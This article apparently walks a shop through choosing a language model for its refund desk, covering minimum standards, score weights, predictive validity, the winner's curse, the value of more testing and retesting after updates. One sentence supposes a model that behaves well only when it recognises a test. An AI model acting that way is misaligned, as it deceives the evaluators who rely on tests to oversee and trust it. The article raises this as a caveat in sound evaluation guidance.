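The shop starts by writing down what the model has to do and which decision the test results will inform. NIST, the US government's standards agency, gives similar advice. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from January 2026, introduces a draft guide for organisations that test language models, and NIST expects the guide to inform buying decisions too. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the draft asks evaluators to record whether a benchmark measures the quality they care about or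 only a proxy for it. It also warns that automated benchmarks work less well for tasks that are subjective, change over time or involve people, and a refund desk's work fits all three descriptions.

A later draft, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), sets out a four-stage assessment based entirely on an organisation's own objectives. The trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights warns compliance staff not to treat the result as a pass mark, because a passing score can make a company confident about something the test didn't cover.

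The shop divides its requirements into two groups. A model that misses any minimum standard is out, however well it does otherwise:

- it grants no refund that the policy forbids;
- it checks the customer's identity before opening an account;
- it replies within 20 seconds.

Among the models that meet these standards, the shop wants the one that best follows its minor rules (logging the reason for a return, explaining when the money will arrive) and responds best to upset customers, at a reasonable price.

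The first standard is there because mistakes with money are common. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, reports that incorrect charges or refunds were the most frequent kind of violation on τ-bench for every model tested. It also reports that most agents can't predict which tasks they will get wrong, so the shop shouldn't count on a model to pass difficult cases to staff.

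The time limit matters because a higher score can come from a slower system. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* describes an industrial maintenance agent that looked things up once per question, answered in 9 to 20 seconds, and was right 50% to 68% of the time. With repeated lookups, it was right about 90% of the time but took around two minutes. A customer with a broken kettle may be less willing to wait that long than an engineer who needs a diagnosis.

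No test can prove that a model never grants a forbidden refund. If the true rate is *v*, the chance of seeing none in *n* opportunities is $(1-v)^n$. At a rate of 1%, the chance of seeing none in 300 opportunities is about 5%, so a clean record over that many is good evidence that the rate is below 1%. If a tenth of the shop's customers ask for something the policy forbids, a 1% rate would still mean up to 30 forbidden refunds a year. The shop can limit the damage more easily by programming the refund tool to reject anything above the $100 cap.

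### Fixing the software

Next, the shop sets up the test scaffold with the same software, tools and policy text it will use with real customers. Otherwise it might choose a model based on how it performed in someone else's software.

The instructions to the model are harder to standardise. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from ten members including the UK, Japan and the EU, advises evaluators in *Best Practice* (2026) to always score models in the same way. But it allows different prompts when the aim is to find out what each model can do, since a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly. The shop will adapt its instructions to whichever model it buys, so it spends half a day adjusting them for each candidate, using practice conversations that it leaves out of the test.

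The same guide recommends checking automated grading against human judgements on a representative sample, and using automated tests for screening alongside human review. The shop can apply its advice on objectives and grading, but the guide doesn't cover agents or tests of how models tend to behave. A refund desk needs both, so the shop will need other sources for them.

### How the weights change the winner

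The shop runs 400 simulated conversations with each model, including 300 opportunities to grant a forbidden refund. Seven models either fail a minimum standard or do worse than both A and B on both qualities. These are the other three:

| Model | Forbidden refunds | Followed every minor rule | Responded to what upset the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 90% | 66% |
| B | 0 | 72% | 80% |
| C | 9 | 84% | 92% |

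The last column is the shop's empathy score. The overall score depends on how much weight the shop gives it:

| Weight on empathy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 84.0 | 74.0 | 86.0 |
| 50% | 78.0 | 76.0 | 88.0 |
| 70% | 73.2 | 77.6 | 89.6 |

Model C has the highest score with all three weights, but it granted a forbidden refund in 3% of its opportunities to do so. Its warmth offsets those refunds in an average, but they still rule it out because they fail the minimum standard.

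The choice between A and B depends on how much weight the shop gives to empathy. A leads by 10 points if empathy counts for 25% of the score, B leads by 4.4 points if it counts for 70%, and they tie at about 56%. The shop should therefore set the weights before it sees the scores, so that nobody can choose weights to suit a favourite.

One way to set the weights is to estimate what each kind of failure costs. Suppose that each time the model breaks a minor rule, staff spend 12 minutes fixing the mistake, which costs $6, and that each reply that misses what upset the customer leads to $2 of extra messages. The weights are then 75% for rule-following and 25% for empathy, and A wins. The $2 is a guess, but B would win only if the true figure were above about $7.70. An owner who values treating people kindly for its own sake can assign a higher cost to an unsympathetic reply.

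Failures in a conversation can cost up to $8, so one point on the combined score is worth 8 cents per conversation, or $2,400 a year.

### Turning a simulated lead into an expected real one

If A's 10-point lead in the simulation carried over fully to real use, it would be worth $24,000 a year. To estimate how much of the lead will carry over, the shop needs three more numbers: the predictive validity *r*, which is the correlation between simulated and real scores, and the standard deviations of models' scores in the simulation ($\sigma_s$) and in real use ($\sigma_r$). The standard deviation is often smaller in real use, because test designers include many hard cases and most real refunds are easy.

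If simulated and real scores have a straight-line relation, a model that scores one point above average in the simulation will on average be $r\,\sigma_r/\sigma_s$ points above average in real use. Subtracting B's forecast from A's gives

$$\text{expected real gap} = r \times \frac{\sigma_r}{\sigma_s} \times \text{simulated gap}$$

With a validity of 0.4, a simulated spread of 8 and a real spread of 5, the 10-point lead becomes 0.4 × 5/8 × 10, or 2.5 points. With a validity of 0.8, it becomes 5 points.

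Each model's real score can also fall on either side of its forecast. If the errors follow a bell curve and are independent, the chance that the leader really is better is

$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{r \times \text{simulated gap}}{\sigma_s\sqrt{2(1-r^2)}}\right)$$

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. This comes to 65% with a validity of 0.4 and 88% with 0.8. The real spread doesn't appear in this formula, so a wrong guess about it affects how much the shop expects to gain but not which model is more likely to be better.

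The 2.5 points depend on the straight line, and the 65% depends on the bell curve as well. Both figures could be wrong in practice. If A behaves well only when it recognises a test, its error isn't ordinary scatter, and the formula will be too favourable to it. Two models from the same company may also share errors, which would make their comparison more certain than the formula implies.

All three inputs should describe the same group of models. If a validity of 0.8 comes from a study of weak and strong models but the spreads come from a few similar finalists, the expected gap will be too large.

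The validity is the hardest input to find. In the study of simulated users by Dou and colleagues, correlations between simulated and human rankings ranged from 0.17 to 0.97, so the shop can't safely take a default from published figures. It can average over several values instead. If it considers validities of 0, 0.4 and 0.8 equally likely, the expected gap is still 2.5 points and the chance that A is better is 68%.

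The shop can also work out how high the validity must be for A to be worth buying. If A costs $9,000 a year more than B, its real lead must exceed 3.75 points (9,000 / 2,400), which requires a validity above 0.6. The shop only needs to know whether the validity is probably above or below 0.6.

### Where the calculation comes from

*The Utility of Selection for Military and Civilian Jobs* (Zeidner and Johnson, 1989) traces how psychologists worked out this reasoning for choosing employees. In the 1920s, the psychologist Clark Hull judged a test by how much it reduced the error in forecasting one person's performance, which he measured as $1-\sqrt{1-r^2}$. By that standard, a test with a validity of 0.5 is only 13% better than chance, and most employment tests looked almost worthless.

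Hubert Brogden showed in 1946 that this was the wrong standard for an employer who wants to pick the best performers from a group of applicants. For that purpose, a test's validity is the share of the possible gain it delivers. If choosing people by their actual performance would save a company $300,000 a year compared with choosing at random, a test with a validity of 0.5 would save $150,000.

The result also applies to the shop's ten models. The best of ten scores drawn from a bell curve averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If the shop could choose the model with the best real results, it would expect to gain 7.7 points (1.54 × 5) over a random choice. If it chooses the leader in a simulation with a validity of 0.4, it can expect to gain 3.1 points, or 40% as much.

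In 1949, Brogden expressed the gain in dollars and subtracted the cost of testing. Lee Cronbach, who later worked on generalisability theory, and Goldine Gleser developed the approach in their 1965 book *Psychological Tests and Personnel Decisions*. Their formula for the gain per person hired is

$$\text{gain} = r \times SD_y \times \bar{z}$$

where $SD_y$ is the standard deviation of performance in dollars and $\bar{z}$ is the average standardised test score of those hired. The expected real gap is the same calculation applied to the difference between two candidates.

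Under this formula, a weak test can be worth more than a strong one. Zeidner and Johnson repeat an example in which a test with a validity of 0.2 gains $5,000 for each systems analyst hired, while one with a validity of 0.6 gains $1,200 for each janitor. The weaker test gains more because good and poor analysts differ much more in value than good and poor janitors do. Similarly, even a perfect simulation would be worth little if the shop's candidates would all do about equally well with real customers.

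Psychologists struggled for decades to estimate $SD_y$. One rule of thumb, which Zeidner and Johnson use as a conservative estimate, puts it at 40% of the average salary. There is no such rule for language models, so the shop's real spread of 5 points is uncertain.

Buying a model is riskier for the shop than hiring is for the organisations Cronbach and Gleser had in mind, which make many similar decisions. When an army recruits thousands of people, its good and bad luck evens out. The shop will have one model answering every customer, so with a validity of 0.4 it has a 35% chance of using the worse model for all 30,000 conversations.

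### Why the top scorer tends to disappoint

The model with the highest score is often a good one that was also lucky, so it will probably score lower if tested again. Economists call the same effect the winner's curse, because the bidder who wins an auction is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, in which the average winning bid was $10.01.

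Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured how much luck raises the leader's score on 14 benchmarks. They repeatedly drew a random sample of each benchmark's tasks, ranked the models on that sample, and checked how far the winner's score exceeded its score on the full set. They then scaled this gap to the size of the full benchmark and subtracted it from the leader's score. On τ²-bench's retail tasks, this lowered the leader's score from 84.2% to 82.0%. On the airline tasks, which number only 50, it lowered the leader's score from 69.0% to 65.9%. In both cases, four of the other six models scored too close to the leader to be distinguished from it.

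They tested the correction by choosing the leader on half of the tasks and scoring it again on the other half. The correction reduced the average overestimate in the leader's first score from 2.4 points to 0.7. It accounts only for the luck of which tasks were in the test, so the corrected score can still be a poor guide to real use.

The effect grows with the number of models the shop tries. If all the candidates were equally good and each score had a standard error of 1.5 points, the leader of two would score about 0.8 points too high on average, and the leader of ten about 2.3. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a more general formula, in which the overstatement also grows with the share of the variation in scores due to noise. According to Xu and colleagues, halving the overstatement takes about four times as many tasks, as it does for the margin of error.

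The top scorer is still the best choice if the shop tested all the models equally thoroughly, but the shop should expect less from it than the score suggests. The formula for the expected real gap already includes this reduction, provided that the validity and spreads are right, so the shop shouldn't subtract it again. If the shop wants an unbiased simulated score for A, it can run A on new conversations that played no part in the choice.

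### How much further testing is worth

A further test is useful only if some plausible result would change the choice. The most the shop should pay for one is the average loss it would avoid by knowing for certain which model to buy. That can be worked out from the same bell curve:

| Value of certainty, over one year | Validity 0.4 | Validity 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B cost the same | $3,700 | $600 |
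| A costs $9,000 more | $4,800 | $2,700 |

The figures are higher when A costs more because the decision is closer. If the shop expects to replace the model after six months, it should halve them. It should also spend much less than these amounts on testing, since no test provides certainty.

These are its options, with staff time at $30 an hour and each simulated conversation at 17 cents:

| Next step | Cost | What it can show | What it leaves open |
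|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 more simulated conversations per model | $340 | Whether A's lead was luck | Whether real customers behave like simulated ones |
| A second simulation | $700 | Whether the lead depends on one set of scenarios | The same |
| Replaying 1,000 of the shop's own conversations | $700 | How each model answers real messages | How the conversations would have ended |
| 200 conversations with recruited people | $1,200 | Large differences, and where people get confused | Small differences |
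| A live trial with 2,000 customers, with staff approving every refund | $2,000 | Real results | Rare but serious failures |

Running more of the same conversations is the cheapest option but the least useful here. A's 10-point lead has a margin of error of only about 4 points, so more conversations are very unlikely to reverse it. They would be more useful if the lead were 3 points.

Replaying the shop's own conversations is a good next step, because it tests both models on real customers' messages without putting anyone at risk. The messages should be recent. OpenAI found that using the latest conversations may reduce forecasting errors, and warns that old traffic may not match what users do after a product change or in another season. July's requests, for example, may be a poor guide to January, when customers return unwanted presents.

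If the shop's main worry is how customers will react, the next step is the test with recruited people. If it mainly wants to know whether A is worth $9,000, the live trial gives a better answer for not much more money. With 1,000 customers for each model, the margin of error on the difference between the models is about 3 points.

The shop replays 1,000 requests, and neither model offers a forbidden refund. It then runs the live trial, and A leads by 2 points. Combining that result with the earlier forecast of 2.5 points barely changes the estimate, because the trial is much more precise than the forecast. A is probably the better model, but the shop buys B because there is only about a 10% chance that A's lead exceeds the 3.75 points that would justify its price.

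If it had tested all ten models in the live trial and picked the best, the winner's curse would have applied again. *Valuing Winners* (2026) describes the same bias in randomised experiments that compare several treatments.

### When the simulation is enough

The shop could have stopped after the simulation if less had depended on the choice. Suppose the model only drafted replies for staff to check, and a point was worth $200 a year instead of $2,400. At equal prices, knowing for certain which model was better would then be worth about $300 a year even with a validity of 0.4, less than any of the further tests would cost.

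Similar prices help because the shop loses nothing by choosing the leader, as long as the validity is above zero. A larger lead also helps. With a validity of 0.4, a 30-point lead gives the leader an 88% chance of being better, the same as a 10-point lead with a validity of 0.8. If the shop can switch models in an afternoon, a wrong choice lasts only until the shop sees the mistake in its records.

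But switching models later, however easy, doesn't recover money already sent to the wrong people, so the shop should check its minimum standards outside the simulation even when A and B are close in every other way. The Princeton researchers make a related distinction in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, where they write that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person but inadequate for working alone.

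### Retesting after updates

The test results apply only to one version of B in one version of the shop's software. The developer may replace the model a few months later, and the new version isn't necessarily better at this job. The Princeton researchers compared models released between early 2024 and late 2025 and found that accuracy rose steadily while reliability improved only slightly. If the developer allows it, the shop should stay on the version it tested until it has tested the next one.

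*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report, collects the difficulties that about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies described at workshops. Participants struggled to keep up with vendors' rapid releases. They wanted a baseline for each system and a threshold that would trigger a review when performance moved too far from it. How often to check remains an open question.

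The shop can keep its 400 simulated conversations and B's results on them as a baseline. Rerunning them costs at most $68. The shop might decide in advance to hold back any new version that grants a forbidden refund or scores more than 6 points lower. If nothing had changed, chance would produce a drop that large less than 1% of the time. The shop should also rerun the test when it changes its refund policy, instructions or tools, since any of these can affect the results as much as a new model.

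A fixed set of test conversations gradually becomes less useful, because each time staff adjust the instructions to fix a failure, the score rises whether or not real customers benefit. The shop should therefore set aside some conversations that staff don't use when adjusting the instructions, and add new ones from recent tickets.

The shop also needs to monitor the real desk, because the simulation can't reveal a new kind of customer or a bank that has started rejecting payments. Rao and colleagues note that once a system is in use, correct answers to check against are often late, expensive or missing. They are easier to get for refunds than for most tasks. Every week, an employee could pick 50 finished conversations at random and compare what the policy required, what the model told the customer and what left the shop's bank account.
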